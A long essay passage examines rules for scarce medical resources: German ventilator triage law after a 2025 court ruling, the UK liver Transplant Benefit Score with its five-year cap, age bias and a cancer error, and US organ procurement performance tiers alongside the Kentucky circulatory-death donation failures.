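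Because that was enough to strike the section down, the judges did not decide whether its content, including the ban on withdrawal, was constitutional. The duty to protect disabled patients, set out in the 2021 ruling, still stands. Verfassungsblog (2025) complained that the court had first blamed the legislature for failing to act and then, four years later, told it that it was the wrong legislature to do so.

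Doctors now decide without a federal triage rule. The law firm Heuking, in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), thought this reduced their criminal risk, though probably only temporarily. That may be too optimistic for a doctor who disconnects Karl. Before section 5c existed, as Dederer explained, a doctor choosing between two patients for a free ventilator could argue that conflicting duties justified the choice. A doctor who withdrew a ventilator from one patient to save another had to rely mainly on an unwritten excuse, under which the act is still wrong but the doctor is not punished. With the statute gone, doctors are presumably back in that position.

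The states have moved slowly. Within days of the order's publication in November 2025, the federal and state disability commissioners called on them in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) to agree on uniform rules at once. In December the Berlin government answered *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), a question from Catrin Wahlen, a member of the city's parliament. It said that all sixteen states should have the same rules but were still discussing how to proceed.

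In *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse* (April 2026), the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, wants to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment that still makes medical sense. It also opposes comparing the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving intensive care. Under that rule Karl and Ines would count as equals even if the ventilator were free, and the hospital would need some other way to choose, perhaps a lottery. This is close to Taurek's coin toss, but the alliance fears that comparing chances lets prejudice in, whereas Taurek would have tossed the coin even with perfect predictions. Dederer would draw lots only when the chances are equal.

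The alliance's fear is reasonable given how poorly SOFA performed, but treating every real chance as equal means ignoring large differences even when doctors can detect them. Independent assessments and written records, which the alliance also wants, would address the prejudice more directly and with fewer deaths.

State health ministers discussed the subject again in Hanover on 10 and 11 June 2026. According to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), they agreed with no votes against that a statute must protect disabled people from discrimination and give doctors legal certainty. They decided to commission a legal opinion, with a draft text, on what such a law must contain and whether the states can pass it themselves or need a federal statute after all. The resolution sets no deadline and does not mention withdrawal.

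## The British liver score: patients ranked by predicted survival

Donor livers are always scarce, unlike ventilators, which hospitals feared running out of during the worst weeks of the pandemic. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has offered many of these livers first to the patient ranked highest by a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. Leaving aside the consent of the dead donors and their families, the score doesn't override anyone's consent, because it only ranks patients. If it wrongs any patients, the wrong must lie in how it ranks them or in how the health service treats those with a low rank.

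### How the score works

Before 2018, each donor liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, and doctors there chose among their own patients according to need. They estimated need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score, or UKELD, a short formula based on a few blood markers. In November 2013 the Liver Advisory Group of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began looking for a better method. According to the body's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group had to recommend the method with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after registration. A year later the working group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, the difference between a patient's expected survival with a particular liver and without a transplant.

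The score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live on the waiting list, and another predicts how long they would live with this liver. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how the designers tested the models on past patients whose records they had not used to build them. They simulated ranking patients by each prediction alone and by the difference between the two predictions, and chose the difference after comparing waiting-list deaths and years of life.

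The heart policy that Anagnostides and colleagues simulated uses the same subtraction. In the liver score, however, both predictions stop at five years:

$$\text{score} = E[\min(T, 5)] - E[\min(W, 5)]$$

Here *T* is how many years the patient would live with the liver, *W* is how many years they would live without it, and *E* is the average over the possibilities the models predict. The hospital of the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the patient or the surgeon declines, the liver goes to the next person on the list.

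The score covers only part of the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS). It applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria, but patients with sudden liver failure come first. Of the livers that reached the ordinary list, 90 per cent went to the pathway for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The scheme selects the other tenth of these livers at random for people with less common conditions, such as unbearable itching, who may badly need a transplant without being close to death. When a donor is declared dead after the heart stops, the liver goes to the regional centre, which may choose any patient on its list.

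### What the five-year cap does

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old are waiting for the same liver.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain counted to five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4 | 30 | 26 | 1 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |

The older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one would gain more than twice as many years from it. The score counts survival only up to five years, so when two patients would both live longer than that with a transplant, each one's score is five minus the years they would live without it. Their order then depends entirely on who would die sooner without a transplant. A somewhat longer cap would not change the order here. With a ten-year cap, the counted gain is 6 years for the younger patient and 9 for the older one, and the younger patient comes first only if the cap is longer than 15 years.

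A target variable is the quantity a model predicts or maximises, which may differ from what its designers care about. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the aim is more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The target variable is the gain in survival within five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers as saying they chose five years because data for that period "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. The same article quotes a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the five-year cap would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain.

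The capped order is not obviously wrong, though, because there will be other livers. If the 65-year-old goes first and the 30-year-old gets a later liver in time, they live about 42 years between them. If she goes first and he dies waiting, they live 31. If he goes first and no later liver reaches her, they live only 16. Treating him first therefore produces more years of life as long as her chance of a later transplant is above

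$$\frac{31 - 16}{42 - 16} \approx 0.58$$

This is the best defence of the cap, but the formula does not estimate that chance. NHS Blood and Transplant's figures suggest the condition may often hold, since 59 to 74 per cent of adults who joined the list after 2018 had a transplant within a year. But those figures cover all ages, and a young patient with a low score can be passed over for each new older patient who joins.

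### Age and cancer

In 2024, researchers estimated how strongly the score favours older people. They calculated scores from representative synthetic data and the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002. The older and younger groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, UKELD, but their scores were very different.

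| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with one, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival differs by 26 days with a transplant and by 598 days without one, so almost all of the gap in scores comes from the waiting-list model. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, which puts predicted survival with a transplant close to 4.5 years for nearly every group. The designers replaced the old system largely to take survival after transplant into account, yet the score mostly measures need.

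Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum severity for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The study suggests he exaggerated a little, but that young patients do have to become extremely ill to get priority.

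Older people with liver disease may die sooner, in which case the score is right to treat them as more urgent. After 2018, death rates on the list became roughly equal across ages, and a defender of the score could reasonably call that fairer than before. But the researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. Their study also modelled scores, largely using one unit's patients, and did not track who received livers.

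The score's treatment of cancer was harder to defend. Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two colleagues pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, that the waiting-list model predicted a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. A longer life without a transplant means a smaller benefit from one, and for most of the first three years the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients.

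The designers had used data from different groups of people to build separate equations for patients with and without cancer, so nobody could spot the problem by reading one set of coefficients. Researchers had to run simulated patients through both equations. Narayanan and colleagues compare the liver score to an earlier model that rated people with asthma as less likely to suffer complications from pneumonia. Those patients did have fewer complications in the data, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the liver score's estimates in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared.

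According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' article, Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet* by arguing that it had reduced deaths on the waiting list, and that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The commenter adds that MELD, the American severity score that the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. Raj and colleagues gave a good medical reason for making some cancer patients wait. But the risk that cancer will return should lower predicted survival after a transplant, and it does not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted life without one.

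### Whether the scheme saves lives

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplant did not worsen. Survival measured from the day a patient joined the list also improved.

The improvement later became harder to see. According to the ninety-month review, by October 2025 the share of patients who died or deteriorated too far within a year had ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on when they joined, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. Within two years, the range was 9 to 14 per cent, compared with 12 to 14 per cent before. One-year survival after transplant had not changed significantly.

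It is also hard to say how much of the early fall in deaths the score caused, because the reform began sharing livers nationally at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need caused most of the fall. The pandemic then disrupted transplants, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows that brain-death donors fell from 785 in 2021/22 to 636 in 2025/26. There is fairly good evidence that the whole reform saved lives in its early years, but much less that predicting each patient's benefit did.

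### Being judged as a record

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, discovered by accident that the score existed and would decide whether she got a liver. The *Financial Times* published her story in November 2023. When she asked the health service how the score worked, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and used it to work out how the score treated people her age.

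Meredith was treated as data in the sense that 28 values settled her place on the list and nothing else about her could affect it. She wasn't used as raw material, because a liver would have saved the next patient just as well if she had never joined the list. Treating patients as data isn't wrong in itself. Two people with the same values get the same score, which protects patients from the kind of prejudice that the Seattle dialysis committee showed.

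But the values leave out how bad a patient's life is while they wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, a patient who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years, too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide while on the list. Neither experience would have raised the patient's score, because the score is based only on survival.

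The lack of an override is the weakest of Meredith's three complaints. Most doctors would like to move their own patient up, and every time one succeeded, a patient at another hospital would move down. The scheme also leaves doctors some discretion over livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. But they are a poorer alternative, with about twice the usual risk of failure according to NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy.

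The lack of an appeal is much harder to justify. An independent panel could check whether a record was wrong, or whether a model had failed for a whole group, without favouring one doctor's patient. In September 2019, for example, an untested change altered the number of patients who appeared in the matching run, and it stayed in place until the 19th. A patient who should have had an offer during that time would have had no way of knowing.

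Patients can decline a particular liver. The ninety-month review found a median of two named offers per patient, though one patient's centre received 34 for that patient. They can opt out of the metric only by leaving the list and giving up the treatment. But if Meredith could veto a rule that ranked her low, a 65-year-old could also veto the rule that replaced it.

But patients can fairly ask for a say in choosing the rule, and theirs was limited. The 2015 warning went through official channels and changed nothing. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives votes on the liver group to the transplant centres and one representative for children, and lists no patient members. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 to January 2026 (Manas, 2025), the organisation's programme manager reported that every organ advisory group now had patient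 partners and needed them for a quorum.

### Did utilitarianism come in unnoticed?

Narayanan and colleagues call the score a case of "sleepwalking into utilitarian ethics". They argue that automation favours goals a computer can add up. Other considerations, such as whether patients deserve help, are left out because no committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for drinking. They don't necessarily oppose a utilitarian rule, but they think the public should choose it democratically.

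This is only partly right about the liver score. The working group compared several methods and openly gave its reasons for the one it recommended. Doctors had already been using a formula. The score is also not very utilitarian. Someone who didn't share Taurek's doubts about adding up different people's gains would want each liver to produce as many years of life as possible, and would usually give it to the younger patient in the example above unless she was likely to get another. The wider scheme puts emergencies first, gives children priority for children's livers and reserves a random tenth of livers for people whose main problem may not be the risk of death.

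Trivedi said patients found the age bias especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through habits such as drinking. Utilitarians ignore whether patients deserve their illness, but someone who believes in equal rights may also refuse to punish drinkers by letting them die. Singer's objection to Harris's rule would also apply to ranking patients by what they deserve, because doctors would have to decide how far each patient had caused their own illness.

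The effect of the cap went largely unnoticed. NHS Blood and Transplant publicised the list of inputs, and people who worry about bias usually look there first. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the output a model predicts often matters more. They note that even in 2024, the developers mentioned the five-year limit in a paper about the score without saying that it pushed younger patients down. The developers used the data they had and did not set out to favour older patients, but the limit meant that no more than five of a young patient's future years would count.

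A committee can correct a choice like this. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models, although the effect was statistically significant. If officials can set aside a statistical estimate for inpatients, they can also decide how much a patient's age should count.

### What a low-ranked patient is owed

A patient near the bottom of the list can demand a good reason for her place, but she cannot demand a liver, because someone else would have to go without. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that a good reason differs from an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. People trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because they trust the trials and regulators behind it. Conversely,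 if an organ program openly reduced a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, nobody should accept the rule, even though everyone would understand it.

The cap fits their distinction. The lack of data beyond five years explains why the score stops there, but it gives a 30-year-old no reason to accept that her later years don't count. She could accept another patient going first if he will die within a year and she will probably get a liver in time. The health service could publish how often patients with her score get a liver in time, so that she could check. If they usually wait until they are too ill for surgery, the reason fails.

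That last step is difficult if the rule is secret or too complicated to follow. Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, accepts that a patient might reasonably use an opaque but accurate model to decide whether to take a particular liver. For allocation, Primc thinks fairness requires more explainability, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate, because the decision affects competing patients and a public resource. She also warns that an explanation of one patient's prediction may not show why the system ranks that patient below another.

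Babic and colleagues are right that an explanation can't make a bad rule fair. But nobody could have judged whether this rule was fair without knowing about the cap, and the cancer error was discovered because outsiders could calculate the scores. Patients therefore need enough information to test the rule's justification. In this case, providing it might reduce accuracy only slightly, because survival after transplant, which was supposed to justify the extra complexity, hardly affects the ranking.

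### The review of the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, told patients to expect a report by the summer of 2025 and said senior managers would make the final decision. In April 2025 the seven patient organisations asked for a peer-reviewed and transparent calculation, a reconsideration of age, and more weight for years gained beyond the cap. They also wanted quality of life to count, with misery on the waiting list raising a patient's priority because a transplant could end it. A QALY count can have the opposite effect, lowering the priority of a patient in poor health.

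A draft that PSC Support discussed in September 2025 accepted much of this. It recommended a score based on need, including quality of life, and said the scheme should not use age without adjustment. It proposed an appeals process for patients, a public tool for calculating scores, and a single system for cancer and the less common conditions, with extra points for some diagnoses. It acknowledged that no well-tested measure of quality of life existed for this purpose.

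A score based on need would not reverse the order in the worked example, because the 65-year-old would still die three years sooner. It would help a young patient who is as ill as an older one but ranks lower because of age. If age does predict earlier death at the same level of illness, leaving it out would mean more deaths among older patients. The draft avoids this by ruling out only the unadjusted use of age, but the size of the adjustment will matter as much as the cap did.

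PSC Support noted that changes advisers had agreed more than five years earlier had still not been introduced. In November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were still studying what effect the recommendations would have. The following month, Derek Manas, the medical director, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the *Lancet* letter about cancer. Manas gave no starting date, and the allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by transplant benefit.

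### A threshold for harm

The British review moved towards need. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, instead keeps the aim of maximising benefit and adds two limits. The first prevents the program from acting on weak predictions. If *μ* is a patient's predicted benefit and *σ* the uncertainty in it, patient *i* beats patient *j* outright only when

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) > 0.95$$

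where *Φ* converts the gap into the probability that *i* really would benefit more. If nobody beats all the others, the leading candidates count as tied and the second limit applies. The program counts how many other patients would still face at least a 30 per cent risk of dying within 90 days if it gave the liver to a particular person. It chooses whoever leaves the fewest, and settles any remaining tie by predicted benefit, with a deduction for uncertainty. One liver can rescue only one patient, so in practice anyone above 30 per cent goes ahead of anyone below it.

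If the 30-year-old's full gain is 26 years and the 65-year-old's is 11, each with an uncertainty of five years, the probability that she would benefit more is about 98 per cent. She gets the liver even if he is likely to die within weeks. If each uncertainty is seven years, the probability falls to about 93 per cent and the two are treated as tied. He then gets the liver if his risk is above 30 per cent and hers is not.

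Lin calls the protection against catastrophic harm non-negotiable, but this order of steps makes it conditional. It also treats a benefit that is certain as if it were large, so if the predictions were precise enough, a gain of one month could be enough to pass over a dying patient. Checking the risk of death first would solve this. As with any threshold, a patient at 29 per cent would still get no protection and one at 30 per cent would get all of it, though Lin's version at least makes the number public and easy to change.

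One argument for the limits is that someone close to death has an especially strong claim to help, and that a small or doubtful gain to another person is a poor reason to refuse it. This is a better argument than the surgeon case or Nozick's objection to using people, which Lin partly relies on. Neither of those quite fits, because passing over a patient on a waiting list doesn't use that patient.

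To test the model, Lin drew 2,000 groups of ten candidates from American liver records and compared its choices with those of MELD. The recipients it chose lived about three months longer on average over the first five years than those MELD chose. The formal model maximises the quality-adjusted years gained from a transplant, but the simulation used predicted survival after transplant, without subtracting how long the patient would have lived without one. The three-month figure also covers only people who received livers. Lin did not subtract the years lost by urgent patients whom the rule passed over, although the threshold exists to protect them.

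## American organ procurement: targets for donors and transplants

The liver score decides who receives an organ. American regulators also use scores to increase the supply of organs, by rating the organisations that collect them. Regulators publish two rates for each organisation, and managers know that they can lose their territory if the rates are low. Their staff talk to doctors and relatives at the bedside. No software in this system selects a donor or overrules a family, so if pursuing higher rates leads to an override of consent, it does so through people who have a reason to want one more donor.

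### How the 2020 rule scores an organisation

About 55 non-profit organ procurement organisations (OPOs) work in the United States, each with a monopoly in its own territory. They ask families about donation, arrange tests and match organs to patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, certifies them. A rule it issued in 2020 rates each organisation in two ways:

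$$\text{donation rate} = \frac{\text{donors}}{\text{potential donors}} \qquad \text{transplantation rate} = \frac{\text{organs transplanted}}{\text{potential donors}}$$

Potential donors are people aged 75 or under who died in the territory's hospitals of a cause that would allow donation. CMS counts them from death records, so an organisation cannot improve its score by reporting fewer of them. CMS adjusts the transplantation rate for age. It then calculates the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for each rate and compares the limits with the previous year's national results. Using the upper limit favours the organisation when its true rate is uncertain.

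| Tier | Upper limits of the two rates | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both reach the threshold for the top 25 per cent | Keeps its territory if it meets the other federal requirements |
| 2 | Both reach the median, but at least one misses the top threshold | Must compete to keep its territory |
| 3 | At least one is below the median | Loses its certification and cannot compete |

Several organisations sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New England Donor Services, Inc. v. United States Department of Health*, they argued that a ranking gives no clear standard to meet, and that by CMS's own estimate the first round could remove nearly 40 per cent of OPOs. The first complaint is only partly right. The thresholds come from the previous year, so every organisation could in principle pass, but none can know its target long in advance.

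The argument for the rule is that people also die when a procurement organisation performs badly. Jennifer Erickson and Denice Ross point out in *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that thousands of organs from willing donors go unrecovered or unused each year, and that the organisations had faced no competition for their territories since the 1980s. An organisation that never answers a hospital's call fails those donors as well as the patients waiting for transplants.

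CMS's *Organ Procurement Organizations (OPOs) Conditions for Coverage Revisions* (2026) credits the reforms with doubling the number of high-performing organisations and cutting the number of underperformers by more than half. Nationally, deceased donors rose from about 11,900 in 2019 to about 17,000 in 2024, and transplants of all kinds from about 39,700 to about 48,100. But donors, who increased by 43 per cent over this period, had already increased by 38 per cent in the previous five years, before the rule existed. Drug overdoses and new ways of preserving organs also added donors. The rule may well have helped, but its effect cannot be measured from the national totals.

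Neither rate includes a term for consent. Suppose an organisation has 100 donors and 1,000 potential donors, a rate of 10 per cent. A patient who dies after the family refuses donation still counts as a potential donor, so overcoming the refusal would raise the rate to 101 in 1,000, or 10.10 per cent. A patient who recovers doesn't count, but if that patient died and became a donor instead, the rate would be 101 in 1,001, or 10.09 per cent. The rate therefore rises almost as much when the organisation takes organs from somebody who would have lived as when it wins over a reluctant family. Only other rules, and the people who apply them, can distinguish between the two cases.

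### Donation after circulatory death

Most deceased donors used to be brain-dead, so they were legally dead although a ventilator kept their hearts beating. In donation after circulatory death, the patient is severely injured but still alive. Doctors and relatives first decide to withdraw life support, and only then may the OPO raise the subject of donation. Its staff ask the hospital for blood tests, scans and sometimes a heart catheterisation, none of which helps the patient.

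Doctors usually withdraw the ventilator in or near an operating theatre. If the heart stops soon enough, the team waits five minutes, a hospital doctor declares death, and the surgeons begin removing organs. Kentucky's OPO allowed 90 minutes for the heart to stop. A patient who was still alive after that went back to a ward.

Donors after circulatory death made up 2 per cent of deceased donors in 2000 and 49 per cent in 2025. In Kentucky, their number rose from 35 in 2020 to 163 in 2024, while the number of brain-dead donors stayed flat.

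The practice need not override anyone's consent. The patient will die once the ventilator is off, the relatives have agreed, and nobody removes organs before death. But it depends on keeping the decision to let the patient die strictly separate from the wish for organs. In January 2025 a national working group was considering whether OPOs should approach families earlier. One member, the ethicist Robert Truog, objected that breaches of that separation in current practice were not reason enough to change the policy.

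### The 2021 case

Early on 25 October 2021, a young man arrived unconscious at a hospital in northern Kentucky after a methamphetamine overdose. An internal memo from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency responsible for transplantation, describes what happened next, based on notes from the hospital and the organ procurement organization (OPO) (HRSA, 2025).

Staff from the local OPO, Kentucky Organ Donor Affiliates, came that day and gave him the lowest possible coma score while he was on three sedatives. Two days later his family decided to withdraw life support. He had registered as a donor, and his next of kin agreed to donation.

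By 28 October he had a strong cough and gag reflex. During a heart catheterisation the next morning he thrashed on the table, followed people with his eyes and tried to grab the source of the pain. Staff sedated and paralysed him to continue the procedure. Hospital workers said this was euthanasia, and the OPO's coordinator told them it was not. At 1:43 that afternoon she recorded that he was awake and would wiggle his toes when asked. Thirteen minutes later she noted a plan to pause his sedation and examine him properly, but the OPO recorded no further examination.

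Instead he received morphine shortly before he met the doctor who was to oversee his death, so she found him resting comfortably. His eyes were open as staff and relatives accompanied him to the operating theatre. There he pulled his knees to his chest, shook his head and wept. After about 45 minutes the doctor refused to go on, calling the process inhumane and unethical, and the man survived.

By registering, he had actually consented to donation, but only after death. That consent did not cover procedures performed while he was waking up, and shaking his head may have been the closest he could come to refusing with a tube in his throat. His relatives had agreed on the basis of a prognosis that was no longer correct.

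A former employee's letter made the case public at a congressional hearing in September 2024. The OPO replied that it was "satisfied and confident" in how it had handled the donation. A committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the body that sets national transplant policy, closed the matter without receiving the records it had requested. HRSA had the matter reopened, and the network then reported no major concerns. The network's president called the man's recovery "kind of a nice story for the family".

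### The review of 351 cases

HRSA asked for other Kentucky cases in which relatives had authorised donation after circulatory death but no transplant had followed. It had enough documents to assess 351. HRSA's March 2025 memo is more cautious than the July announcement by its parent department, HHS.

| Cases | HRSA's memo | HHS's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 103 (29.3%) | Concerning features | Concerning features |
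| 73 of these | Neurological findings that should have prompted staff to consider stopping earlier | Neurological signs incompatible with donation |
| At least 28 | No recorded time of death; some patients went to a hospice, a rehabilitation facility or home | Possibly not dead when procurement began |

The last row matters most because readers could easily take HHS to mean that surgeons cut into 28 living people. In donation after circulatory death, every patient is alive when preparations begin. A missing time of death suggests that the patient survived the attempt, at least for a while, and surgeons transplanted no organs in any of these cases. The memo is good evidence that the OPO pursued patients who were poor candidates, but it gives no evidence that anyone removed organs from a living person.

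HRSA also could not examine patients who became donors, so it could not tell whether the most worrying possibility, that sedation or haste had caused a death, had ever occurred. In one case, in December 2022, a man of 50 began to look around and move purposefully about 50 minutes after doctors withdrew his life support. Staff kept him in the theatre for the full 90 minutes. He later sat up, talked to his family and lived for three more days. The operation had started four hours late, and HRSA thought that he might have died and become a donor if it had started on time, when he was more heavily sedated. This suspicion is reasonable, but the records cannot confirm it.

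Overdoses made such mistakes more likely, because the drugs can make a brain injury look worse than it is. Doctors must rule out their effects before they declare brain death, but no such standard applies to donation after circulatory death. At least 98 of the 351 patients had been poisoned by opioids, amphetamines or cocaine, and the OPO had reported only 28 cases of drug intoxication.

HRSA also found that staff had failed to respect families' wishes. One coordinator told a relative who objected that the patient's registration was legally binding, although Kentucky law required the OPO to get the relative's own authorisation. Staff obtained authorisation for another patient from a brother with a cognitive impairment, and reversed it only after a doctor and a manager objected. In a third case, they went ahead and sought authorisation from two relatives whom hospital workers described as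 "clearly inebriated". Staff did not get real consent in these cases, even where somebody had signed the form.

In December 2024, three months after the hearing, a 44-year-old woman opened her eyes and moved her arms and legs in the operating room. Her next of kin had asked staff not to increase her sedation unless necessary. The visiting surgeon refused to proceed, but the OPO did not stop the attempt until its medical director and three other managers had approved stopping it.

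### Was the score responsible?

The Kentucky OPO had a strong reason to find more donors. In the latest assessment available when HRSA wrote, based on 2021 data, it was in Tier 3, 17 donors short of Tier 2. Its growth then came almost entirely from the kind of donation in which HRSA found the failures.

That explanation is plausible, but the memo does not document its middle step. HRSA quotes no manager who told staff to continue because of the score, and the staff it quotes spoke of honouring the donor's wishes. In one case a supervisor said that a high risk of continued breathing would not affect progress "per policy". People who believe they are saving lives may press on even without a target. The OPO also had more ordinary problems; for example, hospital staff found a coordinator asleep in an empty intensive-care bed. A better test would compare safety failures at organisations just below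 a tier boundary with those at organisations well above it.

Another defence is that the worst errors were in end-of-life care. Hospital doctors, not OPOs, decide that a patient will not recover, withdraw the ventilator and declare death. In the 2021 case, the family had decided to withdraw life support before the OPO approached them about donation. Without donation, the hospital might have withdrawn it a day or two sooner, while the man was still deeply unconscious, so the delay for tests may have given him time to wake up.

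This argument is right about the first mistake, since hospitals that give up on overdose patients too early would endanger them even if nobody wanted their organs. But the OPO saw the patient improve for two days and kept preparing for surgery despite repeated objections from hospital staff, so it shares responsibility with the hospital. Because the OPO wanted organs, one more group at the bedside had a reason to keep to the original plan.

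In *NKF Stands in Support of Patient Safety and Accountability* (2026), Jesse Roach of the National Kidney Foundation, a patient group, called such events extremely rare. They may be rare among all donations, but HRSA's review does not show whether they are, because it covered only failed attempts at one organisation.

### Decertification and the revised rule

The OPO merged with a neighbour in October 2024 and became Network for Hope. HHS then ordered it to define who was a suitable donor and to let any staff member halt a donation. In May 2026, CMS inspectors still found problems with its donor evaluation, review of adverse events and administration. HHS began to decertify the organisation on 5 August.

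Network for Hope strongly disagreed and said it would appeal. According to ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026), the group said it complied with all federal policies and had, more than a year earlier, introduced a safeguard that lets anyone, including relatives, call a pause. Kentucky has since made such a pause compulsory. Healthcare Dive reported that the OPOs' trade association supported decertifying organisations that fall short but urged HHS to publish the evidence behind this decision. The request is fair because HHS described the May findings only in general terms.

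CMS's *Notice to the Public of Network for Hope Organ Procurement Organization De-certification* (2026) set 3 November as the end date for Network for Hope's Medicare agreement. The organisation had 15 business days to ask CMS to reconsider, and could then request a hearing. Rivals cannot bid for its territory until the appeal is over or Network for Hope gives it up. CMS may extend the agreement for a time so that donation continues. It has already handled one such handover, in January 2026, when it gave South Florida to an organisation from Nevada after decertifying the local one (CMS, 2026).

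The grounds for removing Network for Hope were failures of safety and administration, not its tier, so an organisation with excellent rates could lose its certification in the same way. In March, CMS (2026) issued guidance that strengthens this oversight. OPOs may not influence when doctors withdraw life support or declare death, and families must have time to decide without pressure. Inspectors must now cite a violation even if the organisation has already corrected it.

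The tiers remain, however. CMS proposed revising the rule in January 2026, and the lawyers Franco, Huntsman and Bradner (2026) read the proposal as confirming that the agency means to keep them. CMS expected to publish the final version late in the year and to act against Tier 2 and Tier 3 organisations once it took effect 60 days later. As of early December 2026, the revision still appears to be only a proposal. Current agreements expire in January 2027, so some will probably need extensions.

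The lawsuits have not stopped the process. The parties to the Washington case filed an agreement to dismiss it in September. In October, Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported that a Florida judge had allowed the federal rule for removing weak performers, apparently the 2020 rule, to go ahead.

### How Americans record a yes or a no

About 170 million Americans have registered as donors, many of them while renewing a driving licence. Under the model law that most states have adopted, registration is binding after death, and relatives have no right to cancel it. If someone who died had never registered, the decision passes to an agent or to relatives in a fixed order.

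LifeSource, an OPO in Minnesota, went to court to enforce a woman's registration as an organ donor. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit against HCMC for violating rights of organ donor is dismissed* describes how a Minneapolis hospital planned to remove her from life support after relatives objected to donation. LifeSource argued that her decision was irrevocable and that the hospital had to keep her on a ventilator to preserve her organs. The suit was dismissed, and the donation went ahead. The law required only the woman's consent, so her relatives would have overridden her decision if they had blocked the donation.

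Donor registration is much weaker as consent to procedures done while the patient is alive. Someone who ticks a box at a licensing office has probably never heard of donation after circulatory death, let alone agreed to a catheterisation that will not help them. Kentucky's statute defines a gift as taking effect after death, so the OPO must ask the next of kin before it tests a living patient.

Registering a binding refusal is harder than registering consent. The model law lets people refuse in a signed document or a will, or by telling two witnesses during a final illness, and relatives cannot then consent on their behalf. But American registries record donors, and most states have no equivalent list of refusals. Leaving the donor box unchecked does not count as a refusal. Removing one's name from the registry only withdraws the earlier consent, so relatives can still agree to donation.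 Someone who leaves the registry out of distrust may therefore become a donor anyway, unless they have also signed a refusal or told their family that they object.

### Presumed consent

Unlike the United States, many countries treat people as donors unless they object. Their laws differ in how much say relatives have. Austria allows doctors to proceed if the person recorded no objection, though in practice they usually speak to the family. In Spain, England and Wales, staff consult relatives and rarely go ahead against their wishes. People in England can also record a refusal on the national register, a clearer way to say no than most Americans have.

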